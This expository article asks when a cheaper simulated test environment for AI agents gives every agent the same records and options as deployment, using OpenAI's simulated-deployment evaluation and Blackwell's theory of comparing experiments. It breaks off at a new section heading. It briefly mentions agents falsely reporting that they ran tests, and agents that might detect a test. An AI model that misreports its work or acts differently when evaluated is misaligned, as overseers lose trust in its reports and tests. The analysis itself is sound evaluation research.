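# When can a cheaper test environment be indistinguishable to every possible agent?

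## What must a cheaper test environment preserve?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending requests over a network, and uses the results to choose its next step. Before releasing an agent, developers usually test it in a test environment, a simplified copy of the setting where people will use it. The copy costs less than the original, and mistakes made in it do little damage. But because the copy is simplified, an agent that behaves well there might behave differently in the real setting.

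Some simplifications carry no such risk. A robot whose camera records no colour will behave the same way in a room and in a copy of it painted in matching greys, however clever the robot is. Which simplifications are safe for every possible agent is largely a mathematical question, and much of the mathematics is older than AI testing. Part of it comes from statistics, where David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when one source of information is at least as useful as another to everyone who might rely on it. Another part comes from computer science research on when two machines that work differently inside behave alike.

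### A coding agent with imitation tools

In June 2026 the AI company OpenAI described a test in which almost the whole environment was simulated. The test, reported by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, was meant to estimate how a new model, GPT-5.5, would behave as a coding agent inside the company. The researchers took roughly 120,000 past sessions in which employees had worked with GPT-5.4, kept each conversation up to a request from the employee, and had GPT-5.5 continue from there. A coding agent works by calling tools, for example to list files, run a program or query a service. In this test, GPT-5.4 answered those calls by writing what the tool would have returned. To do this, it could look at the original session, run harmless commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, search a database of earlier tool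 calls and their replies, and read from network services without changing them.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, calls the use of real tools "both challenging and potentially dangerous". A single session can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change things outside the conversation, and it is often infeasible to rebuild all of those things as they were at the time. Connecting the untested model to live systems would be worse, because it might leak private data or damage something during the test, which are the harms the test is supposed to predict.

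Elsewhere the motive is mainly to save resources. Coding agents normally work inside containers, sealed packages that hold a project's code and the other software it needs to run. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists the drawbacks: many projects fail to build inside a container, training an agent means storing and moving huge numbers of containers, and running programs in them takes so much computing that it limits how many attempts an agent can make. The system replaces only the running of programs. When the agent runs one, a language model predicts the printed output, the error messages and the exit code. File operations stay real because they take very little computing and a language model might make up files that do not exist.

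*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated office tools with the real ones and found that a baseline simulator returned generic error templates where the real server gave specific error codes. The difference could matter because an agent may well use an error code to decide what to try next. Worse, a simulator can report changes that never happened, contradict itself within one reply, or lose track of something the agent did twenty steps earlier. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues on ordinary chat, mismatches between simulation and reality seem to have made one misbehaviour look about twenty times rarer than it turned out to be.

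### Agents, histories and interfaces

An *agent* is anything that receives outcomes and chooses actions, whatever its design or ability. GPT-5.5 with its tools is an agent, and so is a script that types the same command forever. An *action* is whatever the agent sends out, such as a tool call or a message to the employee. The *outcome* is everything the environment returns after an action, including any reward. For a coding agent, this is mostly text on a screen. In the system of Sun and colleagues, it also includes a final score of 1 if the repaired program passes all the required tests and 0 otherwise.

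The *history* is the sequence of actions and outcomes so far, and the *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent picks its next action from its history. The *deployment environment* is the real setting that evaluators want to learn about from the test, here OpenAI's live code and services. The *test environment* is the cheaper setting used in its place, here GPT-5.4 and its aids.

The last term matters most. An environment's *interface* is the full set of probabilities of all outcome sequences given all action sequences. In symbols, it gives

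p(y₁, …, yₜ | a₁, …, aₜ)

for every length t, every sequence of actions a₁ to aₜ and every sequence of outcomes y₁ to yₜ. Computers, files and employees appear nowhere in it. Neither does the agent, because the interface covers actions that a particular agent would never take.

The definition covers whole sequences because matching single replies is not enough, as the following example shows. Suppose a coding agent uses a server that starts out healthy or faulty with equal probability. The agent can run the tests or restart the server. A test run passes with probability 0.9 on a healthy server and 0.1 on a faulty one. A restart always returns the word "done" and leaves the server healthy, and nothing else changes the server's condition. The agent sees only the replies, so healthy and faulty are *hidden states*.

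A fair coin could replace this server for one test run, but not for two or more. The chance that the first run passes is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, which the coin matches. But a pass is also evidence that the server is healthy, so after one pass the chance of another is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while the coin's chance stays at 0.5.

A better stand-in keeps a tally of passes minus failures and uses Bayes's rule to set the probability of reporting a pass. That probability is 0.5 when the tally is zero, 0.82 at plus one, 0.18 at minus one and about 0.89 at plus two. After a restart, the stand-in returns "done", discards the tally and reports passes with probability 0.9 from then on.

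| Result of two test runs | Real server | Fair coin | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass, pass | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| pass, fail | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| fail, pass | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| fail, fail | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The tally agrees with the server on longer sequences too, with or without restarts. Nothing inside it is healthy or faulty, and yet it has the same interface. (It is no bargain, admittedly. The server has two states and the tally can grow without limit.)

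Language models that play the environment have trouble with this hidden part. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 400 tool calls from 167 small software systems and asked them to predict both the reply and the new state of the system. When a call changed nothing, the models almost always correctly left the state alone. When a call did change something, they got the entire new state right only 10 to 23 percent of the time. Even when a call changed at least three things and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still got the reply exactly right in 50 to 64 percent of cases. In the same way, a stand-in could answer "done" to the restart but leave the server faulty, and the agent would find out several test runs later, or never.

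These figures may understate how well a model could serve as a stand-in, because the models answered without extended reasoning and the scoring counted a wrong timestamp as an error, although a stand-in only has to produce timestamps with the right probabilities. They may also overstate it, because Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct state before every call, which a simulator in a long session may not have.

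### The brain in the vat

If a tally can replace a server, how much else could an evaluator throw away? Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, approach this question through an old thought experiment that the philosopher Hilary Putnam put in its modern form in 1981. A brain floats in a vat, and a computer reads its outgoing signals and feeds back the signals that a body in an ordinary world would have produced. If the computer does this correctly, the brain may have no way to tell that it is in a vat.

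Rosas and colleagues argue that an AI agent's only access to the world is through the actions it sends and the outcomes it receives. A test environment therefore has to preserve only the possible actions, the possible outcomes and the statistical relation between them. Testing a simple robot, for example, doesn't require simulating the quantum physics of the whole planet. In principle, there should be a compressed world that the agent cannot distinguish from the full simulation, "irrespectively of how smart or powerful it may be".

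That last clause is the surprising one, since a very capable agent ought to be good at spotting fakes. The reason it does not help comes from writing the probability of a history as a product:

P(history) = P(the policy picks these actions, each given the history before it) × p(y₁, …, yₜ | a₁, …, aₜ)

The first factor depends only on the agent, and the second, the interface, depends only on the environment. If two environments have the same interface, a given policy produces every history with the same probability in both. The first factor is very different for a brilliant agent than for a script that types one command forever, but for any given agent it is the same in both environments. Any experiment the agent might devise to detect the test is already part of its policy, so it can't do better than chance at guessing which environment it is in.

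A test environment can need far fewer states than the original. Rosas and colleagues describe a robot that handles a deck of cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. A standard deck of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders. Replacing every card with a blank one of the same colour reduces this to about 5 × 10¹⁴ without changing the interface. It is harder to determine how far environments can be reduced in general.

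All this rests on assumptions:

- The list of actions and outcomes is complete. If the agent can measure how long a reply takes, the delay belongs to the outcome and the stand-in has to reproduce it.
- The match is exact, for action sequences of every length, including those that no present agent would try. Rosas and colleagues speak of "perfect reconstruction".
- Outcomes depend on past and present actions and never on future ones.
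- The same policy enters both environments, so the agent does not arrive with a tip-off about which one it is in.
- Somebody knows the deployment environment's interface well enough to copy it.

In exchange, the argument assumes nothing about the agent's policy, architecture or abilities.

### What evaluators want to know

Evaluators usually care about histories only as evidence for a claim about the agent. There are two kinds of claim, and each places different requirements on the test.

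A *capability claim* is a statement about what an agent could achieve at its best. An example is "This agent can repair the fault within an hour", and one genuine repair within that time would be strong evidence for it.

A *propensity claim* is a statement about what an agent will do and how often. An example is "In about two sessions out of a thousand, this agent will falsely report that it ran the tests." No single session could establish this claim.

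Others draw a similar distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) separates the tasks a model can complete from the behaviours it may exhibit along the way, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines propensities as what a system "tends to do". According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), most testing so far has been about capabilities. Even in capability tests, evaluators observe behaviour. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability from successfully showing it, so a failed attempt proves less than a successful one.

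### Three demands that sound alike

An evaluator who wants a test environment "equivalent" to deployment could mean any of three things, and the two-state server is enough to distinguish them.

The strictest requirement is *the same records for every agent*, which means that every history must have the same probability in both environments under every policy. The tally meets this requirement, as does any stand-in with the right interface.

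Someone who cares only about capability might settle for *the same achievable outcomes for every agent*, with "outcome" in its everyday sense. Whatever some policy can bring about in either environment, some policy, perhaps a different one, must be able to bring about in the other. If the words "pass" and "fail" were swapped in the real server's replies, an agent that aims to release its code only when the server is healthy could still do exactly as well by reading the words the other way round. But the swap would change the records, and an agent that takes "pass" at face value would release its code at the wrong times.

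A cheaper test environment could also preserve *the same results for one agent*. Suppose an agent always restarts the server before doing anything else. A stand-in that has no faulty state and passes nine test runs in ten gives this agent the same results as the real server. But an agent that skips the restart will see its first run pass with probability 0.9 on the stand-in, compared with 0.5 on the real server. It could also get two passes in a row without a restart 81 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent on the real server, so the stand-in also misrepresents what is achievable.

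An environment that produces the same records also meets the other two demands, which are weaker, and neither of which guarantees the other. For a propensity claim about one known agent, the same results for that agent would be enough, but an evaluator can seldom confirm them in advance, because that requires watching the agent in deployment. Williams and colleagues instead compared GPT-5.4 in the simulated environment with GPT-5.4 in real sessions and found similar rates of misbehaviour. This is evidence about those rates for GPT-5.4, but they wanted to assess GPT-5.5, and the check applies to that model only to the extent that the two use their tools in similar ways.

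## When does one source of information serve every decision maker at least as well as another?

An evaluator who cares only about what agents could achieve can accept a test environment whose records differ from deployment records. It is easiest to work out how much they may differ when an agent receives one signal, makes one decision and stops. Statisticians have had a complete answer for this case since 1953.

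### Experiments and garblings

The server from before is healthy or faulty with equal probability. A coding agent must now decide what to do after a single report from a monitoring program. The report is either "healthy" or "faulty", and it is right 80 percent of the time in either condition. The payoff of the decision depends on the server's condition, which is called the *state*.

An *experiment*, in Blackwell's sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state. Nobody has to be experimenting, so the monitoring program counts. With finitely many states and signals, an experiment is a matrix with one row per state and one column per signal. Call this one P:

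| P | Report "healthy" | Report "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Server healthy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Server faulty | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A *garbling* is a signal made from another signal by adding noise that does not depend on the state. If the report passes through a bad connection that flips it with probability 0.25, the agent receives a report that is right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65. The connection is a matrix too. Call it K, with a row for each signal that goes in and a column for each signal that comes out. Here K has 0.75 on the diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, and the new experiment Q is the matrix product

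Q = PK, or Q(y | s) = Σₓ P(x | s) K(y | x).

The definition requires that K not depend on the state s. A connection that flipped every incorrect report and no others would turn the 80 percent signal into a perfect one, but the result would not be a garbling because the flips would depend on the state.

### Blackwell's theorem

Take any two experiments P and Q about the same states. According to Blackwell's theorem, the following three conditions are equivalent:

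1. Q is a garbling of P, so that Q = PK for some noise matrix K.
2. Every expected-utility maximiser does at least as well with P as with Q, whatever its prior beliefs, its possible actions and their payoffs. (Such an agent updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and picks the action with the highest average payoff.)
3. Every state-by-state distribution of actions that an agent can achieve with Q, it can also achieve with P. An example of such a distribution is "release the code on 65 percent of healthy servers and 35 percent of faulty ones".

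When they hold, P *dominates* Q. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, compared experiments by what they make attainable, an idea he took from unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He showed that a garbling is never more useful than the original, but could prove the converse only for two states. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

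The easy direction works by imitation. Suppose an agent has a rule for acting on the 65 percent signal but receives the 80 percent signal. It can reverse the report with probability 0.25, using its own random numbers, and apply the rule to the result. In each state, its actions then have the same distribution as if it had received the 65 percent signal. In symbols, a rule D for Q produces the action distributions QD = P(KD), and KD is a rule for P. So the first condition implies the third. The third implies the second, because an expected payoff depends only on how often each action occurs in each state.

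The third condition implies the first. If the possible actions are the signals of Q, and an agent with Q repeats the signal it receives, the resulting distribution is Q itself. By the third condition, an agent with P can also achieve this distribution, which requires a rule K with PK = Q.

The hard part is to get from payoffs to noise. Suppose Q is not a garbling of P, and collect all the matrices PK that any noise could produce with Q's signals as outputs. This set is closed and convex, since a mixture of two noise matrices is a noise matrix, and Q lies outside it. A flat surface must therefore separate the two, which means that there are numbers u(s, y) with

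Σ u(s, y) Q(y | s) > Σ u(s, y) (PK)(y | s) for every K,

where the sums run over all states s and signals y. Now read each y as an action and u(s, y) as its payoff in state s, weighted by the prior probability of s. The left side is what an agent earns with Q by taking the action that each signal names. The right side is what it earns with P under the rule K. So there is a decision for which Q is better, and the second condition fails. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) uses a more general separation theorem to make the same move when signals can vary continuously.

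### Two signals that cannot replace each other

In a finite problem, P dominates Q exactly when there is a matrix K with nonnegative entries and rows that sum to 1 such that PK = Q. These constraints are linear, so a linear program can either find K or show that none exists. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes code for a numerical variant, which looks for the K that brings PK closest to Q and checks whether any gap remains.

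A second monitoring program reveals the server's condition half the time and otherwise returns a blank, whether the server is healthy or faulty. Noise cannot turn this half-blank signal into the 80 percent signal. On a healthy server, "healthy" would have to come out 80 percent of the time. Revealed reports supply at most 50 percentage points of that, so at least 60 percent of blanks would have to become "healthy". On a faulty server, "healthy" could come out only 20 percent of the time, so at most 40 percent of blanks could become "healthy". No noise can meet both requirements. Noise also cannot turn the 80 percent signal into the half-blank one, because it cannot make a fallible report certain. Solving for the K that would do so gives a "probability" of −1/6.

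The theorem then implies that each signal is better for some decision. If the agent only has to guess the state, it is right with probability 0.80 using the 80 percent signal. With the half-blank signal, it is right whenever the program reveals the state and half the time otherwise, so its overall probability of being right is 0.75.

Now suppose the agent can release the code, which is right if the server is healthy, or repair the server, which is right if it is faulty, or leave the matter to an engineer. A right act pays 1, a wrong one costs 10 and abstaining pays 0. With the 80 percent signal, acting on the report earns 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average, so the agent does best to abstain every time and gets nothing. With the half-blank signal it acts when it is certain, abstains on a blank and earns 0.5. (These payoffs are also an instance of the separating numbers in the proof, with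 abstaining as the action that the blank names.)

| Decision | 80% signal | 65% signal | Half-blank signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the state: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Act or abstain, an error costs 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Act or abstain, an error costs 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The order reverses once the penalty for a wrong act exceeds one and a half times the reward for a right one. A test environment that used the half-blank program in place of the 80 percent one would therefore understate how well agents can guess in deployment and overstate how well they can act when the penalty for mistakes is high. No single correction to the scores would fix this, because the direction of the bias depends on the size of the penalty.

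Often, neither of two sources dominates the other. Renou and Venel (2023), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, recall an example from the statistician Erich Lehmann. One instrument gives a reading spread evenly within 1/3 of the true value, and another gives a reading spread evenly within 1/2. Neither dominates, even though the first looks better. The first fails to dominate because no added noise turns its narrow even spread into exactly the wide one.

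A small change in probabilities can also break dominance. Blackwell considered a yes-or-no signal that is "yes" with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in three states. Adding noise to this signal keeps the middle probability halfway between the outer two, so a signal with probabilities 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 is a garbling of it, but one with 0.25, 0.51 and 0.75 is not. There is a theory of approximate garbling for cases like the second, which is nearly a garbling.

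### The same comparison in terms of beliefs

An agent that starts from even odds and receives the 80 percent signal then believes the server is healthy with probability 0.8 or 0.2. The 65 percent signal leads to 0.65 or 0.35. The half-blank signal leads to 1, 0.5 or 0, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These updated beliefs are called *posteriors*. For each signal, they average 0.5, the agent's starting belief.

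Garbling pulls posteriors together. Of the "healthy" reports that come out of the bad connection, three quarters went in as "healthy", where the right belief was 0.8, and a quarter went in as "faulty", where it was 0.2, so the right belief after a garbled "healthy" report is the weighted average, 0.65. P dominates Q exactly when P's posteriors are a *mean-preserving spread* of Q's, meaning that Q's distribution of posteriors can be turned into P's by scattering each belief around its old value while keeping that value as the average. Checking this for one prior is enough if that prior gives every state some probability.

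When there are only two states, optional bets can test whether P dominates Q. An agent with belief p gains p − t if it accepts a bet with threshold t, and nothing if it declines. P dominates Q if and only if the average of max(p − t, 0) is at least as high with P for every t. At t = 0.5, the average is 0.15 for the 80 percent signal and 0.125 for the half-blank one. At t = 0.9, the averages are 0 and 0.025, so neither signal dominates the other. They cross at t = 0.6, the belief needed to justify acting when an error loses the agent 1.5.

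Two experiments are *Blackwell equivalent* if each is a garbling of the other or, equivalently, if they produce the same distribution of posterior beliefs. A monitoring program that prints "OK" instead of "healthy" is equivalent to the original. So is one that adds a random serial number to each report, as long as the number is unrelated to the server's condition. A test environment can therefore change the wording or omit the serial numbers without affecting what any agent can achieve in this one decision.

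If the test's signal is a garbling of the deployment signal and not equivalent to it, some policy could match in deployment whatever an agent achieves in the test. But a poor test result may be due to the noise in the test's signal, so it doesn't show that an agent must do poorly in deployment.

### More information in bits is not enough

*Mutual information*, the average reduction in uncertainty about the state, measured in bits, cannot replace this comparison, because a signal can carry more of it and still serve some agents worse. At even odds, the half-blank signal carries 0.5 bits and the 80 percent signal carries 0.28, yet an agent that has to guess the state does better with the 80 percent signal. The half-blank signal also carries more information at every other prior that leaves the state in doubt, which follows from a formula in *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison*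 (2024).

Dominance is a much stricter standard than mutual information. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information for Linear Codes* (2024) lists thresholds for signals of this kind. By those thresholds, a program that reveals the state 28 percent of the time carries at least as many bits as the 80 percent signal at every prior, but it would have to reveal the state 60 percent of the time to dominate that signal. Mutual information uses one measure of uncertainty, entropy, while dominance requires a signal to do at least as well on every measure of uncertainty that rewards spread-out posteriors. Dominance therefore implies at least as much mutual information, but the converse does not hold.

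*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a stranger example. There are three states, 0, 1 and 2, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. A *sharp* signal returns the digit 0 with probability 1, 1/3 and 0 in the three states. A *blurred* signal first replaces a state of 0 or 1 with a fresh draw from those two, with equal probability, and then runs the sharp signal on the result. It returns the digit 0 with probability 2/3, 2/3 and 0. Measured in bits, the blurring loses information about the state, since the sharp signal carries about 0.66 bits and the blurred one about 0.31.

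But suppose the agent earns 1 for correctly naming state 1 or state 2, and nothing when the state is 0. It can earn 1/2 on average with the blurred signal but only 3/8 with the sharp one. Much of what the sharp signal adds concerns state 0, where the agent earns nothing whatever it answers, while the blurred signal lets it name state 1 correctly two thirds of the time instead of one third. The example is consistent with the theorem because the blurring adds noise to the state before the signal forms, whereas a garbling adds noise to the signal afterwards. Merging hidden states that seem alike is a natural way to simplify a test environment, but it can make the task easier.

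For this pair, the order in bits does not hold for every prior, though Rauh and colleagues present it as if it does. If state 0 is impossible and the other two are equally likely, the blurred signal carries 0.46 bits and the sharp one 0.19. In the half-blank example, the order does hold for every prior.

### Several readings of the same state

If P dominates Q, then n independent readings from P dominate n from Q, because the agent can garble each reading separately. Blackwell asked in 1951 whether the reverse also holds, and the running example shows why it does not.

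Two half-blank readings reveal the state with probability 0.75. Two readings of the 80 percent signal are both right with probability 0.64, both wrong with probability 0.04 and in conflict with probability 0.32. An agent can now reproduce these probabilities by adding noise to the half-blank readings. It treats two blanks (probability 0.25) as a conflict and splits the remaining 0.75 into 0.64 for two right reports, 0.04 for two wrong ones and 0.07 for a conflict. So neither signal dominates after one reading, but the half-blank signal dominates after two. It now also gives a better chance of guessing the state correctly, 0.875 against 0.80.

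In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019) show that with two states, and leaving aside certain ties, one experiment dominates another in all large enough samples exactly when every one of its Rényi divergences is higher. These divergences are a family of measures of how far apart an experiment's distributions in the two states are. Dominance at one sample size does not guarantee dominance at larger ones. In one of the paper's examples, two runs of one experiment dominate two runs of another, but three runs do not dominate three.

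Mu and colleagues conjectured that similar conditions would be enough for three or more states. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, September 2026) disproves the conjecture with two experiments that have three states and only two signals each. In P, the first signal has probability 1/2, 1/5 and 4/5 in the three states, and in Q it has probability 1/2, 2/5 and 11/15. P and Q satisfy all the conjectured conditions, but P does not dominate Q at any sample size.

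The argument uses two likelihood ratios for each record, its probability in state 1 and its probability in state 2, each divided by its probability in state 0. For n readings, the two ratios of any record from P multiply to (16/25)ⁿ, so all of P's records lie on one curve. The record from Q that consists entirely of second signals lies on the same curve. A garbling can only average the ratios of P's records, and an average of different points on the curve falls off it. A garbling could therefore produce Q's record only from a record of P with the same two ratios, which would require a power of 4 to equal a power of 9.

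Liu also gives a decision problem in which the difference between P and Q shows after one reading. An evaluator reads a log from an AI agent that is either honest or misbehaving in one of two ways, with all three possibilities equally likely. Continuing deployment scores 2 if the agent is honest, and an audit scores 1 if the agent is misbehaving. The best policy has an expected score of 0.67 with P and 0.71 with Q.

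### Agents that are not ideally rational

Which decision makers the theorem covers depends on the version. The version about achievable actions assumes nothing about beliefs or preferences, so it holds for any agent that can carry out an arbitrary rule, including a randomised one. The version about payoffs assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule. An agent that fails to do either can end up worse off with better information.

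Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, showed this for agents that violate *independence*, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion. Many people violate it, for example by preferring a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million.

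Suppose such an agent has an 11 percent chance of being allowed to choose between the sure million and the 10/11 gamble. If it must commit beforehand, it picks the gamble, which gives it a 10 percent chance of $5 million overall. Now suppose someone offers to tell it, for free and before it chooses, whether it will get the choice. The agent foresees that if it learns it will, it will take the sure million. That would give it an 11 percent chance of $1 million overall, which it likes less than the 10 percent chance of $5 million, so it declines the information.

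Wakker's argument assumes that the information changes nothing else, such as the agent's desires or the effort of deciding, and he grants that a critic may find this circular. It also assumes that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to a single gamble with the probabilities multiplied. *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”* (Sobel, 1989) makes this second assumption explicit. In any case, the information does not remove any of the agent's options. The agent could still take the gamble after hearing the good news, but it expects that it won't.

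Errors in updating can do similar damage. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, considers an agent that starts at even odds between two states and can take an action that gains 20 in the first and loses 30 in the second. Doing nothing yields 0, so the agent should act only if it believes the first state's probability is above 0.6. Suppose a signal justifies a probability of 0.5625, but the agent overreacts and believes 0.625. It then acts and loses 1.875 on average. It would do better with no signal, because it would stay at even odds and do nothing.

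Underreaction is less harmful. Under many forms of it, a signal never leaves the agent worse off than no signal, but a more informative signal can still leave it worse off than a less informative one. For example, an agent's belief might always be halfway between the prior and the correct posterior. One signal gives correct posteriors of 0, 5/8 and 7/8, each with probability 1/3. A garbled version merges the upper two into a posterior of 3/4. After the merged report, the agent's belief is 5/8, so it acts whenever it should and earns 5 on average. With the original signal, its belief after the middle report is only 9/16, so it misses that opportunity to act and earns about 4.6 on average.

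Whitmeyer considers updating rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever signal produced it. He proves that Bayes's rule is the only one of these under which more information never hurts and always helps in some decision.

These failures concern dominance. Blackwell equivalence is more robust because equivalent experiments give the same distribution of correct posteriors in every state. An agent that distorts posteriors in a fixed way and acts only on the resulting belief therefore makes the same mistakes equally often with either experiment. This is no longer guaranteed if the agent reacts to something other than the posterior, such as whether the report reads "OK" or "healthy".

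## What changes when the agent acts over many steps?

The one-decision theorem does not account for timing, because the agent receives its whole signal before it acts. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two buttons is right. One environment displays the right button before the agent's first press, and the other displays it just afterwards. The agent has the same information by the end of a session in both, so the two environments are Blackwell equivalent if each session is treated as one long signal. But an agent that must press at once succeeds with probability 1 with the early display and 0.5 with the late one.

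A test environment could easily change when an agent learns that an action has failed. A real service might accept a request and report a failure ten minutes later, while a simulated one returns the error immediately. Agents could then avoid mistakes in the test that no agent could avoid in deployment.

### Garblings that cannot look ahead

A *sequential experiment* gives the probability of each sequence of signals in each state. The agent receives one signal per step and acts after each. Copying the second signal into the first position turns the late display into the early one. The noise matrix of the one-decision theory allows this because it takes in and puts out whole records, but an agent about to press its first button does not have the second signal yet.

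A *causal garbling* makes each new signal only from the signals received so far, the signals already made and fresh noise. In symbols, Q is a causal garbling of P if

Q(y₁, …, yₙ | s) = Σ P(x₁, …, xₙ | s) K₁(y₁ | x₁) K₂(y₂ | x₁, x₂, y₁) … Kₙ(yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

where the sum runs over all sequences x₁ to xₙ and no K depends on the state s. With the late display, x₁ is a blank, so nothing made from it can point to the right button.

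Greenshtein (1996), in *Comparison of Sequential Experiments*, proved that P serves every agent at least as well as Q in every dynamic problem exactly when Q is a causal garbling of P. These problems include those in which the payoff depends on the whole sequence of actions. As before, the easy direction holds because the agent can imitate Q by simulating, at each step, the signal Q would have given and acting on it. de Oliveira (2018), in *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams*, gives a simpler proof of Blackwell's theorem that extends to this case, and calls causal garbling "adapted garbling".

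Greenshtein found a pair of experiments that passes the ordinary garbling test for the first signal, for the first two signals, and so on, but still fails the causal test. *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (Whitmeyer and Williams, 2024) reworks the example with simple numbers that can also describe a server.

The server is healthy with probability 0.8. Two monitoring programs each send one report, with independent errors. The strong program is right with probability 3/4 and the weak one with probability 2/3. The agent is better informed after one report if the strong one comes first, and equally well informed after two in either order. There seems to be no reason for any agent to want the weak report first.

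Suppose a strong and a weak program each report whether a server is healthy or faulty, and the agent must either release its code or repair the server. Releasing earns a reward of 1 if the server is healthy and 0 if it is faulty. Repairing earns 1 if the server is faulty and 0.9 if it is healthy. The agent can act after the first report, or wait for the second and lose a small amount of reward, below about 0.02. Whichever program reports first, the best policy is to repair at once if the first report is "faulty", and otherwise to wait and release only if the second report is also "healthy". The order therefore doesn't affect the final decision, but it affects how often the agent waits. The first report is "healthy" with probability 0.65 if it comes from the strong program and 0.60 if it comes from the weak one, so the agent's average reward is slightly higher when the weak program reports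 first.

Greenshtein also shows that having the better of two independent readings first is best in every problem only if the better reading is equivalent to the worse one plus an independent extra reading. An agent could then act on the part equivalent to the worse reading now and keep the extra part for later. Measurements with normally distributed errors meet this condition, because a reading with error variance 1 is equivalent to two independent readings with error variance 2 each.

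The strong monitoring report is not equivalent to a weak report combined with an extra reading. A weak report multiplies the odds that the server is healthy by 2 or 1/2. With any particular extra reading, the two possible combined multipliers would still differ by a factor of 4. The strong report's multipliers are 3 and 1/3, which differ by a factor of 9.

### Weaker orders for narrower classes of problems

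Greenshtein's condition is demanding because it covers so many problems. In *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems*, Whitmeyer and Williams (2024) consider only problems where the total payoff is a sum of one term per step, each depending only on the state and the action at that step. For these *separable* problems, one experiment dominates another exactly when, at every step, its distribution of posteriors is a mean-preserving spread of the other's. Renou and Venel state the same condition as a separate garbling for each step. The garblings need not be consistent across steps, because the agent can simulate a new history at every step, even one that contradicts the history it simulated a step earlier. By this standard, having the strong report first is better. The waiting-cost problem isn't separable, since the second action matters only if the agent chose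 to wait.

The class is narrower still if the agent faces the same decision at every step and the steps have fixed weights. Renou and Venel show that the experiments then need to be compared only on average. For each experiment, a step is drawn at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and the agent receives everything it would have received by then. One experiment dominates the other exactly when the signal it produces in this way dominates the other's signal.

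One example has two steps with equal weight. One source gives nothing at the first step and the full answer at the second. Another gives a hint at the first step, which is right with probability 7/12, and nothing at the second. At a random step, the late answer is equivalent to the half-blank signal, which gives the answer half the time and nothing otherwise. Adding noise to that signal can produce any report that is right up to 75 percent of the time, so the late answer dominates the hint. In separable problems neither source dominates, because the payoff might depend only on the first step, when only the hint is available.

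| Problems covered | What must be a garbling | Strong report first or weak report first | Late answer or early hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dynamic problems | The whole sequence, causally | Neither dominates | Neither dominates |
| Separable problems | The signals so far, at each step | Strong first dominates | Neither dominates |
| The same decision twice, equal weights | The signals so far, at a random step | Strong first dominates | Late answer dominates |

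Whitmeyer and Williams prove that if the weights are fixed and never increase from one step to the next, an agent does at least as well when information arrives at step 1 or step 3 with equal probability as when it always arrives at step 2. So a test environment that replaced a variable delay with its average would tend to understate what agents can achieve in problems of this kind.

Making the agent more patient can also switch which source is better and then switch it back. In an example adapted from Renou and Venel, a thorough source reveals the state at the first of three steps with probability 0.01 and otherwise at the third. A hasty source reveals it at the second step with probability 0.4 and otherwise never. The thorough source is better for an agent that cares only about the first step. The hasty source is better if each step counts half as much as the one before, and the thorough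 source is better again if all steps count equally.

These weaker orders are of limited use for AI agents, because an agent's early actions often restrict its later ones. For example, an agent may be unable to recall code it has released. Renou and Venel prove that when past decisions can limit future ones, even problems with fixed weights require Greenshtein's full condition.

Another restriction is to consider only agents that can wait. *Weighted Garbling* (Kim and Obara, 2026) studies problems in which the hidden state changes over time and the agent can repeat an experiment many times before making one irreversible choice. With two states, experiments can then be ranked by comparing only their most extreme posteriors. Only the half-blank signal can lead to certainty, so it is at least as good as the 80 percent signal for every agent if the deadline is late enough and the initial belief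 is not too extreme. Roughly, this is because the agent can wait for a revealing report before acting.

All of these comparisons assume that the agent has no other source of information. Suppose a program reports only whether the server's condition matches a secret coin toss, with heads standing for healthy. By itself, this report gives no information about the server, and the 80 percent report dominates it. But an agent that has learned the result of the toss elsewhere can work out the server's condition for certain. In *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals*, Whitmeyer and Williams show when one source is at least as good as another whatever else the agent might know. At every step, the first source's signals so far must reveal either the state or what the other source would have returned by then.

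### When actions change the environment

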